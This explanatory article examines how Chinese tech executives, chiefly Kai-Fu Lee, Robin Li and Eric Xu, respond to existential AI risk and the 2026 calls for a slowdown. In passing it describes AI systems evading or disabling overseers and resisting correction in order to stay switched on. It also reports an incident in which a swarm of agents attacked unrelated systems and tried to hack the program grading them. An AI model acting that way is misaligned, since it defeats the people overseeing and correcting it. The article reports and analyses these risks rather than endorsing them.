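# Chinese tech leaders who dismiss existential AI risk, such as Kai-Fu Lee

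## What it means to dismiss existential AI risk

Existential AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about machines escaping human control when computers were still new. Governments and companies have seriously debated the danger since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and some of China's best-known technology executives have played it down. They include Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor who once ran Google's business in China and later founded the AI company 01.AI; Robin Li, who co-founded and runs the search company Baidu; and Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and AI chips. People who doubt that China would ever agree to limits on AI cite these executives as evidence, while MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from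 China* (2026) collects Chinese statements of concern.

"Dismiss" only loosely describes how these executives respond to existential AI risk, so it helps to define that risk first.

### The worry and its vocabulary

The *Statement on AI Risk*, released by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, on May 30, 2023, expresses the concern about existential risk in one sentence. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside ..." such as pandemics and nuclear war. The accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research; the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; and some professors at Chinese universities.

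That sentence contains a factual claim, that AI could cause extinction, and a claim about priorities, that preventing this belongs alongside preventing nuclear war. It doesn't call for a slowdown. Three signatories ran the companies building the most capable systems, and they kept building them after signing. A person can therefore reject the factual claim, accept it but reject the priority, or accept both and still oppose a pause. Much of the confusion about who "dismisses" the risk comes from treating these three positions as the same.

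Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) makes this testable by using a well-educated adult as the standard and giving machines adapted versions of psychologists' tests for people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly as well as those where it would be impossible. It also distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system evades or disables its overseers, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens.

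Humans could lose control to AI without going extinct. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) defines existential risk to include human extinction, near-extinction, and a future in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI systems hold political power but allow people considerable freedom in private life. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for extinction, because most public debate is about extinction. An executive who dismisses the risk of extinction may therefore still take loss of control seriously.

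Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to extinction. One is misuse or accident, which does not require AGI. Researchers once used an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. A system that did the same for pathogens could enable a small group to cause a pandemic.

The other route to existential catastrophe is an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want, so a system may learn something slightly different. Bengio and colleagues give a small example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A very capable agent would have reason to resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent stays switched on and has more resources. If it can also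 do AI research, it may help produce a more capable successor, which produces another (recursive self-improvement), until nobody can outwit the result. Each step is open to dispute, and the different kinds of "dismissal" start from these disputes.

### Five positions

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) separates objections about priorities from objections about technical feasibility. Five positions are enough to start judging what an executive has said.

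| Position | In one sentence | Does the speaker deny the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Impossible or ill-defined | Nobody can build it, or even say what "it" is. | If "impossible", largely yes; if only "ill-defined", not yet |
| 2. Far off | It may come, but not for a long time. | Denies that it is near |
| 3. Other harms first | It could happen, but other harms deserve attention first. | No |
| 4. Against slowing down | The danger is real, and slowing down is the wrong answer to it. | No |
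| 5. Silence | I have nothing to say about that. | Unknown |

One serious argument that superintelligence is impossible, set out by Cappelen and colleagues, is that intelligence may not be a single quantity. It combines learning, reasoning, language and creativity, and improvements in each need not make a machine "more intelligent" overall. In that case, "superintelligence" may not refer to anything. One reply comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines a being that thinks ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster. A better reply, because it avoids the disputed word, is that millions of machines with only human-level ability could be dangerous enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons.

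Calling AGI ill-defined is a much weaker claim than calling it impossible, though the two claims are often made together. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) faults most definitions of AGI, including the educated-adult standard, on the ground that human thinking is not truly general either. Someone can accept that criticism and still fear AI, because a system can be dangerous even if no one can classify it. Whether a system counts as AGI also depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that systems tested in 2025 failed the educated-adult standard, however strong they were in other areas, because it requires parity in every mental ability, including long-term memory. A system that fails such a standard can still be quite capable of doing harm. Even if AGI were proven impossible, the risk from misuse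 of AI would remain.

People who call the danger far off usually point to the limits of present methods. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. It concluded that there was plenty of time because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. It also held that developers must eventually face the existential risk, so it is a poor example of denial.

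This position can become outdated even if its holder never changes their mind. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, so the Brookings argument that there is plenty of time has lost its main support. An old remark about a distant danger is weak evidence of what the speaker thinks today. Distance also doesn't make the danger small. Cappelen and colleagues consider a span of a few thousand years, over which a delay of fifty years hardly matters.

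Someone can rank extinction risk from AI below another harm without dismissing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in 10,000, which is an expected loss of 800,000 of the eight billion people alive. The official also believes that faulty medical AI will kill 50,000 people, and that the available budget could either halve this toll or reduce the extinction risk by only one percent. Spending the money on medical AI safety would save 25,000 lives, while spending it on extinction risk would save 8,000 in expectation, so the official funds medical safety first. A critic could object that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, or that the money would reduce the risk by more than one percent. The two would then disagree about values or effectiveness, but both think the risk exists.

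One example is a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, AI researchers who objected to the Center for AI Safety's statement. They called extinction by a rogue superintelligence "not an impossibility" and supported some research on it, but they opposed making it a global priority. They compared it to a large asteroid strike, which could end the species but which societies spend little on preventing. They also warned against treating extinction as an infinite loss, because infinity times any probability above zero is infinity, so even the most remote chance of extinction would outrank everything else.

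They are a borderline case of this position, because they also thought the scenario "extremely unlikely". If a speaker thinks the probability is small enough, ranking the risk lower amounts to denying it in practice. So it matters whether a speaker puts other harms first because those harms are more certain or easier to reduce, or because the speaker privately thinks there is no chance of extinction.

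A common defence of ranking existential risk below other concerns is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for this, because attention to current harms had held steady or grown alongside the talk of extinction. They acknowledged that some trade-offs are real, since work such as cleaning biased training data may do nothing against a rogue system.

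Someone can oppose a pause in AI development and still believe that AI poses an existential risk, for example because they doubt that a pause would work. Cappelen and colleagues, who take the danger very seriously, list reasons to doubt that a ban on more powerful AI would hold: the whole world would have to agree, every participant would gain from cheating, and the line between permitted and forbidden systems would be unclear.

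Someone who expects rivals to carry on regardless can refuse to stop AI research and still fear extinction. Richards and colleagues arguably overlooked this. They asked why researchers who really believed in the risk did not want to stop all AI research at once, and because most would refuse, they inferred that most must at some level regard extinction as remote. Xu's remark of September 2026, made just after several American AI chiefs had called for a slowdown, looks closer to refusing to stop despite fear than to denying the risk. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Speed up their pace’* that Xu suggested Chinese developers may need to go faster until they too could "feel the risks", which would make little sense if Xu thought the risks imaginary.

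The remaining case is silence, which is weak evidence if worried people often keep quiet. The Center for AI Safety introduced its statement by noting that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all executives are worried, and that 80% of the worried ones and 95% of the unworried ones say nothing. An executive's silence then lowers the chance that they are worried from 50% to about 46%. Silence would be strong evidence only if worried executives usually spoke up. If just 20% of them kept quiet, the figure would drop to 17%. The same caution applies to missing signatures. Meta's leaders did not sign in 2023, but there is better evidence about Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, who said in 2024 that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades". That puts his view of the timing in the second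 row of the table.

The table omits people who think superintelligence is possible, perhaps even soon, but expect it to be harmless because humans will still be able to switch it off. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, made this argument in 2016 when he asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. He was plainly denying the risk, though he later changed his position. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a machine far better than people at planning and persuasion would anticipate attempts to switch it off. An executive who says that humans will always stay in charge may be making a prediction or instructing engineers to ensure it.

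### Trying the positions on statements

Some invented remarks are easy to classify. "The idea of a machine that is generally smarter than people is meaningless" belongs to position 1. "AI could kill us all one day, but fraud is happening now and my staff are working on that" belongs to position 3. "AI scares me, but if we stop, our competitors won't" belongs to position 4.

A speaker who says "Machines like that are fifty years away, and the layoffs start this year" is making two claims: that the danger is far off and that another harm will come first. New evidence could disprove one without disproving the other. If AGI arrived in five years, the speaker would be wrong about the date but might still be right about the layoffs. Quoting the remark as proof of complacency is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which claim they mean.

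Real answers can be hard to assign to one position. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Asked for the biggest misconception about such risks, one respondent wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" This answer rules out only one approach, so although it resembles position 1, the respondent may expect another approach to succeed next year. Another respondent objected to the focus on rogue AI and pointed to harms that build up slowly, such as inequality and autonomous weapons that make wars more likely. That respondent is still worried about a catastrophe, but from causes other than rogue AI.

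Executives often say things on stage that can't be classified without a follow-up question, such as "We must not let fear hold back progress." This sounds like position 4, but position 4 includes an admission that the danger is real, and the remark does not. The speaker may think AGI is a fantasy, a problem for the next century, or a serious threat that a pause would make worse. To classify the remark, someone would have to ask the speaker whether the fear is justified.

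## Kai-Fu Lee: distant AGI, urgent job losses

From about 2017 to 2021, Kai-Fu Lee told interviewers that a takeover by machines was too remote to worry about and that job losses were the real danger. Since then he has moved his predicted date for AGI much closer and raised his estimate of job losses.

Lee earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he built the first system that could recognise continuous speech from any speaker, according to Zuckerman's 2019 interview, *Kai-Fu Lee on the Power of A.I. to Transform Humanity*. He then worked at Apple, founded the laboratory that became Microsoft Research Asia, and ran Google's business in China from 2005 to 2009. His venture capital firm, Sinovation Ventures, invests in Chinese start-ups, many of them in AI. He founded 01.AI in May 2023, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *李开复：AI时代人的优势在“右脑”，可做出数据不能预测的事情* (2026).

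Lee invests in AI and profits from public confidence in it, so some skepticism about his reassurances is fair. It shouldn't be strong, because telling people that AI could take half their jobs is a poor way to build that confidence.

### One breakthrough, two forecasts

Lee's 2018 bestseller, *AI Superpowers*, starts from the claim that deep learning, in which a many-layered network learns patterns from huge amounts of data, was the field's great discovery, and that the task now was to apply it. "Much of the difficult but abstract work of AI research has been done," he wrote.

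In a 2018 Council on Foreign Relations talk, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee said the triumphs reported in newspapers came from engineers applying one algorithm to many tasks, much as earlier engineers had found many uses for electricity. Readers mistook these triumphs for signs that machines would keep growing smarter until they took over. Lee saw only new uses of the same algorithm, so he was "pretty confident" that human-level AI would not arrive within twenty years. He didn't rule it out entirely, because a responsible scientist a thousand years ago would have seen no way for people to fly.

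Lee had been blunter in an essay from about 2017, *A Blueprint for Coexistence with Artificial Intelligence*. He saw "no engineering basis" for fears of superintelligence and thought the necessary breakthroughs "unlikely to be solved for a hundred years, if ever". He still declined to guarantee that scientists would never make them.

Lee also forecast that China would catch up with the United States. He reasoned that if the age of discovery was over, engineers, entrepreneurs and data would matter more than brilliant scientists. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Chinese companies had three to four times as many users as American ones and three to four times as much data on each, or roughly ten times as much data in all. He admitted that his forecast assumed no "deep learning 2.0" was coming, which "may very well be wrong". If one did come, the United States would probably lead.

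A new breakthrough would therefore undermine both forecasts, and Lee's later remarks suggest that one did. He has said that China was easily seven years behind when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*, reports that Lee still considers the United States "way ahead" on breakthroughs, although he puts Chinese models only six to twelve months behind.

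In 2018, Lee did worry about an unemployment crisis. He predicted in *AI Superpowers* that AI would be able to take over roughly 40 to 50% of American jobs within fifteen years, which was at the high end of economists' estimates. Lee thought many economists counted only direct swaps, such as one robot for one cashier, and missed cases where a whole way of doing business disappears. For example, his firm had funded an app that decided on loans in seconds. If such apps spread, banks would have no loan officers left.

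In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he warned that many people would lose not only wages but also their sense of meaning, which could lead to depression, substance abuse and suicide. Fortune (2018) quoted him as saying that countries other than the two AI powers would be "left to pick up the scraps". He wanted displaced workers to move into jobs that depend on compassion, an idea that came out of his treatment for lymphoma in 2013, which convinced him that he had neglected the people he loved. According to Asia Society's *Why a Leading AI Expert Is So Optimistic About Humanity's Future*, he favored government subsidies for modestly paid work, such as teaching, over a universal basic income.

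Even so, he didn't want to slow the technology down. If the United States held back self-driving trucks to protect drivers, he told IEEE Spectrum, "the only outcome is that China will catch up".

### A dozen breakthroughs by 2041

Lee made his most careful case against AGI arriving soon in *AI 2041* (2021), which he wrote with the novelist Chen Qiufan. It runs as follows:

1. AGI would have to match human intelligence in every way, including creativity, strategic thinking, reasoning, counterfactual thinking, emotions and consciousness.
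2. Researchers have made little progress on these abilities and barely understand some of them.
3. Supplying them will probably take a dozen more breakthroughs like deep learning.
4. The field has had one such breakthrough in more than sixty years.
5. The next twenty years will not be vastly more productive than the last sixty.
6. So AGI is unlikely by 2041.

Lee's argument depends on the fifth premise, which he doesn't state. One breakthrough in sixty years works out to a third of a breakthrough in twenty, and at that pace a dozen would take 720 years.

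The table shows how much depends on the length of the list if breakthroughs arrive at random, once every sixty years on average.

| Breakthroughs still needed | Average wait | Chance of getting them all within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 720 years | About 3 in a quadrillion |
| 3 | 180 years | 0.5% |
| 2 | 120 years | 4% |
| 1 | 60 years | 28% |
| 0 | None | The argument no longer applies |

On these assumptions Lee didn't need a dozen. If even one breakthrough were missing, AGI by 2041 would still be less likely than not.

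But one breakthrough in sixty years is a poor guide to the rate. It is statistically compatible with a true average as high as 5.6 per sixty years (the top of the usual 95% range), or nearly two every twenty years. At that faster rate, the chance of a dozen by 2041 is still below one in a million, but the chance of at least one rises to about 84%. Lee's conclusion is therefore very safe if the list of breakthroughs is long, but if the list is short, it depends almost entirely on a rate that nobody knows.

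The third premise also assumes that each missing ability needs a new idea. Scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, might supply some of these abilities without new ideas. Lee recognized that computing power mattered, saying in Noema's *How AI Will Advance In The Next Two Decades* that the field was "a little stuck" because the best systems needed so much of it. But a shortage of computing power is a different obstacle from a shortage of ideas, and money can fix it.

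Lee's list of requirements for AGI has changed over time. In *The Art of AI*, a 2020 interview with Project Syndicate, he said AGI was "many decades away" and named six abilities it would need: learning across several domains, learning independently of any domain, understanding language, common sense, planning, and learning from a few examples. He treated self-awareness, empathy and humour as a further step, towards emotionally intelligent robots. A year later he included emotions and consciousness among the requirements for AGI itself.

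In a *People's Daily* interview from about the start of 2025, which 01.AI republished as *人民日报专访李开复*, Lee said that ChatGPT had been the first system to show general intelligence. He meant that it understood human knowledge much as a college student does and could quickly learn more in any discipline. He said newer models could make deductions and solve very hard mathematics and physics problems they hadn't been specifically taught to solve. This gave him hope of AGI "within the coming decade". He defined AGI as AI "overall smarter than any human being", which is closer to superintelligence than to the usual meaning of AGI.

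This was a hope rather than a forecast, but the coming decade ends around 2035, and Lee had previously thought AGI unlikely even by 2041. He also described OpenAI's strategy of spending ten times more every eighteen months until a model "beats humans". He objected that China couldn't afford this strategy, but didn't say it would fail.

A defender of the 2021 argument could reply that ChatGPT was a breakthrough and not just a bigger model. Lee seems to think so, since in August 2026 he named it alongside the iPhone and reusable rockets. But then the field has had two great breakthroughs little more than a decade apart, and the argument assumed too low a rate of breakthroughs. If ChatGPT was mostly scaling, the argument's list of breakthroughs needed for AGI was too long. Either way, the case for "not by 2041" is much weaker than it looked.

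Lee's 2021 list also includes traits a machine wouldn't need to be dangerous, such as emotions and consciousness. In 2019 he reassured Zuckerman that AI had "no desire to control us", but a system can pursue the wrong goal without desiring anything.

Lee understands this mechanism well. In *AI 2041* he blames the harms of social media on systems "single-mindedly optimizing a single objective function", such as clicks, without regard for users' well-being. He presents this as a fault in today's narrow systems, while people who fear a loss of control expect the same fault in far more capable ones. In 2021 he therefore disagreed with them mainly about how capable AI would become and when, and he has since moved towards their view on both points.

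### Autonomous weapons

Lee is calm about superintelligence but worried about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. In *AI 2041* he asks readers to imagine "a $1,000 political assassin" and calls it "a clear and present danger". In *The Third Revolution in Warfare*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Lee (2021) ranked such weapons with gunpowder and nuclear arms. In 2018 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that they were the worst case for AI because they could bring about "an almost eradication of another country". He was personally most concerned about terrorists, who could use a fairly open technology and would ignore any treaty.

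It is less clear whether this amounts to an existential threat. A promotional description of *AI 2041*, which Harvard's Belfer Center carried for an event, mentions AI's "existential perils for life as we know it", but that phrase covers AI in general, and a blurb is weak evidence of an author's beliefs. Lee himself described to the Council the near-destruction of one country, which is a catastrophe but not human extinction. A war in which several countries did this to one another could approach the near-extinction that some philosophers include in existential risk.

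So Lee dismissed the risk of catastrophe from a rogue superintelligence but took seriously the risk from human misuse of AI, which his argument about breakthroughs does not rule out.

He was still optimistic about solutions. In *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live*, an excerpt from the book, Lee (2021) called visions of an AI apocalypse "usually speculative or exaggerated" and expected regulation and new technology to deal with the risks. His examples were circuit breakers, which prevent electrocution, and anti-virus software. These precedents are encouraging for harms that society can survive and learn from, but much less so for a weapon whose first large-scale use might kill millions.

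### The 40% forecast in 2026

Lee hopes for AGI, but his company has turned to more ordinary business. The state news agency Xinhua, in 新华网's *新华访谈丨对话李开复* (2026), says 01.AI has moved its headquarters to Hangzhou and now focuses on helping traditional companies adopt AI. Lee told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Chinese companies in general exist to make money and "not so much to win AGI". His remark is about business plans, and a founder who decides AGI is too expensive to pursue can still expect someone else to build it.

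Lee has been more open about changing his mind on work. At a launch event in July 2026, he said that AI had overtaken people at programming and that many companies now used it to write more than 90% of their code, according to 凤凰网科技's *李开复：AI是工具，程序员无需担忧被替代* (2026), a Chinese technology report. But he thought programmers had the least to fear, because AI was a tool that could do unlimited work for them.

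In August he was less reassuring about other jobs. Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) reports his advice to leave any field that is rich in data, since people can't compete with AI there. He said AI lacks a "right brain", meaning intuition and creative thinking. He considered plumbing safer than factory work because every home presents a different problem, though IT之家 reports that he gave such open-ended manual jobs only a five-to-ten-year advantage.

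Ganglani (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*, reports that on December 2 Lee revised his 2019 forecast that AI would displace about 40% of jobs worldwide within fifteen years. He now called that figure "a very conservative estimate", because language models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had advanced faster than he predicted. Lee said the work most at risk included analysis, brainstorming and strategy, along with "a lot of execution".

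Lee's estimate has changed less than the headline suggests. His book had already given a range of 40 to 50% for the United States, and he told IEEE Spectrum that about half of the world's jobs were in danger. "More than 40%" could still fall within the book's range. The kind of work he expects AI to do has changed more.

| Ability | Lee at the Council on Foreign Relations, 2018 | Lee in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
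| Strategy | AI can't do it, because it spans many domains | At risk (Ganglani) |
| Having new ideas | AI can only "replicate, emulate" | Brainstorming is at risk (Ganglani), but AI couldn't have come up with the iPhone (Beijing Daily) |
| Warmth and trust | Human | Still human (Beijing Daily) |
| Taking responsibility | Not on his list | Human, because AI "can't take accountability" (Ganglani) |

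Mathematics is a harder test of the second row than office brainstorming. Retraction Watch, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), reported that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on October 6, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and had withdrawn three the next day over a sign error. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

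That is a result on fewer than one problem in ten. But a system can't copy a new proof from its training data, and where the model worked from a single prompt, nobody guided it step by step. This is very hard to reconcile with Lee's 2018 claim that AI can only replicate and emulate. It also bears on the list in *AI 2041*, which includes creativity and reasoning among the abilities that Lee thought needed breakthroughs.

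Lee's August 2026 position holds up better. People chose the problems, and Lee argued that no data would have suggested trying to build the iPhone. Deciding what is worth attempting may still be a human strength, but this is a much narrower claim than the one he made in 2018, which covered strategy and invention as a whole.

### Has Lee changed his mind about extinction?

Lee now treats the possibility of AI escaping control as an engineering problem. In February 2026 he discussed it with Jiang Changjian, a scholar and television host. In his summary of the conversation, which appears in the Global AI Innovation Governance Center's *Jiang Changjian in Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026), Lee mentions Geoffrey Hinton's concern about runaway AI and asks how to build "a robust constraint framework". He recommends making AI systems explainable and confining them to sandboxes, closed environments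 for running software safely, "instead of lingering in fear".

Lee still rejects fear, but on different grounds. In 2018 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that "a lot of the dystopians actually are not AI experts", and in the same talk credited Hinton with inventing deep learning. Hinton is now one of the dystopians, so Lee can hardly make that argument today. Nor would anyone need to engineer a constraint if the worry still had no engineering basis.

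Lee barely examined the control problem in his December remarks. He told Ganglani that a company could add "10,000 AI workers, each with IQ 300", as long as a human directed them and answered for the results. He didn't explain how one person could check the work of thousands of systems far cleverer than any human. He said that AI can't be accountable and asked what anyone could do to punish it: "Unplug the machine or remove the software?" He meant that unplugging a machine is pointless as a punishment, but people who fear a loss of control doubt that humans would still be able to unplug it.

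Lee's reported remarks from February, July, August, November and December 2026 don't mention human extinction, and he is not known to have withdrawn or repeated his earlier dismissal that year. His silence is even weaker evidence of his views than most executives' would be, because he has a reason to sound hopeful whatever he privately thinks. As Parsons (2021) explains in *Twenty Years From Now*, Lee believes that too much negativity could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

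Lee has openly corrected only his forecast about jobs. He has also abandoned, much more quietly, the distant date for AGI that his reassurance about superintelligence depended on. Writers who quote "no engineering basis" as his current view are citing a conclusion from about 2017, and he no longer holds its main premise.

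## Robin Li, Eric Xu and the case against slowing down

Kai-Fu Lee's reassurance about superintelligence depended on AGI being far away, but most Chinese arguments against slowing down don't. Robin Li thinks too little innovation is more dangerous than too much. Eric Xu thinks Chinese developers may have to build stronger models before they can judge the danger. Chinese officials and analysts say a slowdown would mainly benefit American companies.

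### Robin Li on too little innovation

On May 18, 2023, two months after Baidu launched its ChatGPT rival, ERNIE Bot, Li gave a speech on large AI models at the opening of the 7th World Intelligence Congress. Pandaily's *Baidu’s Robin Li Says AI Cannot Replace Humans* reports that he called the unpredictable risk of carrying on from inertia "without inventing, creating or progressing" "the biggest threat to humanity", greater than the uncertainty that innovation brings.

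This line is weak evidence of what Li thinks about extinction, though it sounds like an answer to people who fear it. He gave the speech twelve days before the Center for AI Safety released its statement. According to Pandaily, he had just been discussing whether AI would take people's jobs, and had argued that earlier industrial revolutions created many new jobs as well as destroying old ones.

On May 22, 2024, Li told an audience at VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris, that "the fear is that AI technology isn't improving fast enough". He thought AGI would probably take more than ten years, longer than the two to five that some people expected, according to Yicai, a Chinese financial news service. He also said slow progress would mean forgoing economic gains, because a country's output depends on its population and AI as good as humans could give France the productivity of eight billion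 people. The day before, at the French president's palace, he had said that companies such as Baidu must make sure AI develops responsibly.

Li explained his position most fully in a November 2025 interview with TIME, published the following January. Campbell (2026), in *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, quotes him as "not even convinced" that AGI exists, by which he meant one model that is "better than anyone at every aspect". In eighteen months, Li had gone from calling AGI distant to doubting the idea itself. Baidu trains its own models for particular uses, such as search and computer-generated presenters who sell goods on live video. Li's doubt about AGI offers little reassurance about safety, because a model could fall short of his definition and still be superhuman at hacking.

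Li accepted that "there should be guardrails", but he wanted regulators to stay "a half step back", watch how the technology evolves, and then set the right rules. He said regulators can hardly understand AI better than its developers, and that a rule that gets ahead of the technology becomes a "speed bump for innovation".

Li's 2023 speech compared innovation with no innovation at all, whereas a slowdown would only delay some of it. Delay would still do harm, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, accepts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that began the slowdown call, he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. To use invented numbers, if advanced AI will one day prevent 30 million deaths a year, postponing it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the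 chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points, since 0.4% of eight billion people is 32 million. Someone who calls stagnation the biggest threat to humanity must therefore believe that the risk of extinction is tiny or that a delay would barely reduce it, and Li argued for neither.

Another weakness in his case for late rules is that they work only if people survive the first failures. His approach suits Baidu's robotaxis. A crash may kill someone, but regulators can then investigate and change the rules. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, they might not get another chance to write rules.

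Li told TIME that a year earlier he "couldn't even imagine" AI looking as powerful as it did by then. If the head of a leading AI company can't see a year ahead, a regulator who waits to see the technology before drafting a rule may finish it too late, even if the rule is meant to be only half a step behind.

Li's best reply is that early rules are guesses about systems nobody understands yet. He reminded TIME of the American calls in early 2023 to delay new models by six months. Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. But he thinks today's models are powerful enough to learn from, so Li's reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now.

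Some rules don't require much understanding. Li said that in China a company can't put a self-driving car on the road until a regulation allows it, while an American company can go ahead unless a regulation forbids it. Chinese regulators therefore acted before robotaxis were common, yet Baidu was running them in about 22 cities by the time of the interview.

Jack Ma, co-founder of the online retailer Alibaba, went much further than Li. In a 2019 debate with Elon Musk, he said it was impossible that machines would control people.

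### Eric Xu on risks that Chinese developers can't see

Xu answered the slowdown call on September 17, 2026, five days after Amodei's essay, when he spoke to reporters at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai. Reuters (2026), in *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, quotes him at enough length to reconstruct his reasoning:

1. American companies have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are.
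2. They may therefore perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot.
3. So Chinese developers may need to speed up until they can perceive those risks too.
4. Meanwhile, the industry must balance developing AI against managing its risks.

Xu's reasoning assumes that the danger is real. The Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026) reports in *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* that Xu expected Chinese developers to reach the same judgement as the leading American ones once they had caught up with them.

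Xu said "maybe" a lot, though, and didn't specify which risks he meant. He granted that the most advanced models may be dangerous in ways that weaker ones are not, but he didn't say they could end humanity.

Stan quotes a similar view from Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who told the Wall Street Journal that AI is progressing faster in the United States, so people in American labs "may see more dangerous things" than their Chinese counterparts. That supports Xu's claim about perception, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers should hurry.

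Some evidence also indicates that Chinese developers can see more than Xu suggested. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Chinese laboratory leaders openly discuss recursive self-improvement, one of the two developments that alarmed Amodei. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the process "a very plain idea". However, someone can pursue self-improving AI without seeing it as a threat, and jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried Anthropic's researchers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

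Even if Xu is right that American developers see more, Chinese developers could learn from what the Americans report, just as other countries learned from Chernobyl that reactors can explode. Amodei's essay describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation of it. In the week Xu spoke, OpenAI promised to regularly disclose unexpected behaviour by its models.

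That same week, Huawei forecast as many as 900 billion active agents by 2035 and named agent security as a crucial technology. It too was preparing without first-hand experience, because nobody has built those agents yet. If Huawei can do that, Chinese developers can prepare for dangers that their American rivals have already described.

Xu could reply that researchers need to study accidents directly, not just read about them. To test a safeguard against some kind of misbehaviour, they need a model capable of that misbehaviour. Amodei makes the same point when he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Both men think developers learn about the worst dangers from powerful models, but Amodei concludes that companies with such models should slow down and study them, while Xu concludes that companies without them should catch up. Xu's reasoning would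 give Chinese developers grounds to slow down once they caught up, although he didn't promise that they would.

Speeding up might not gain them much. Amodei dates the recent acceleration to about the summer of 2026. If Chinese models are six to twelve months behind, as Kai-Fu Lee estimates, they will reach that level between about early 2027 and that summer at their current pace. Going faster would bring this forward by a few months and leave less time to prepare safeguards.

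By then the American companies would also have advanced and might be seeing new risks. A Chinese company that kept accelerating until it could see everything the Americans saw would stop accelerating only when it had caught up with them.

Chinese researchers could see the dangers sooner if American companies let them inspect the models. Amodei wants companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and in principle some of those evaluators could be Chinese. It is hard to imagine Washington allowing this while it restricts chip sales to China, so Xu's argument is at least understandable. But in that case the obstacle is political distrust, and building faster would probably make it worse.

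### Whose interests would a slowdown serve?

Amodei published his essay on September 12, 2026. He feared that a swarm like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed "pacing" rather than a halt. Under his plan, companies would admit outside evaluators, and companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Within hours Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would take similar steps.

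In the essay, Amodei also urged Washington to stop China from buying advanced AI chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smugglers (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world.

The replies to these demands came mostly from Beijing. Stan also reports that the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony". The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) carried the foreign ministry's call for all parties to develop AI together "for good and for all".

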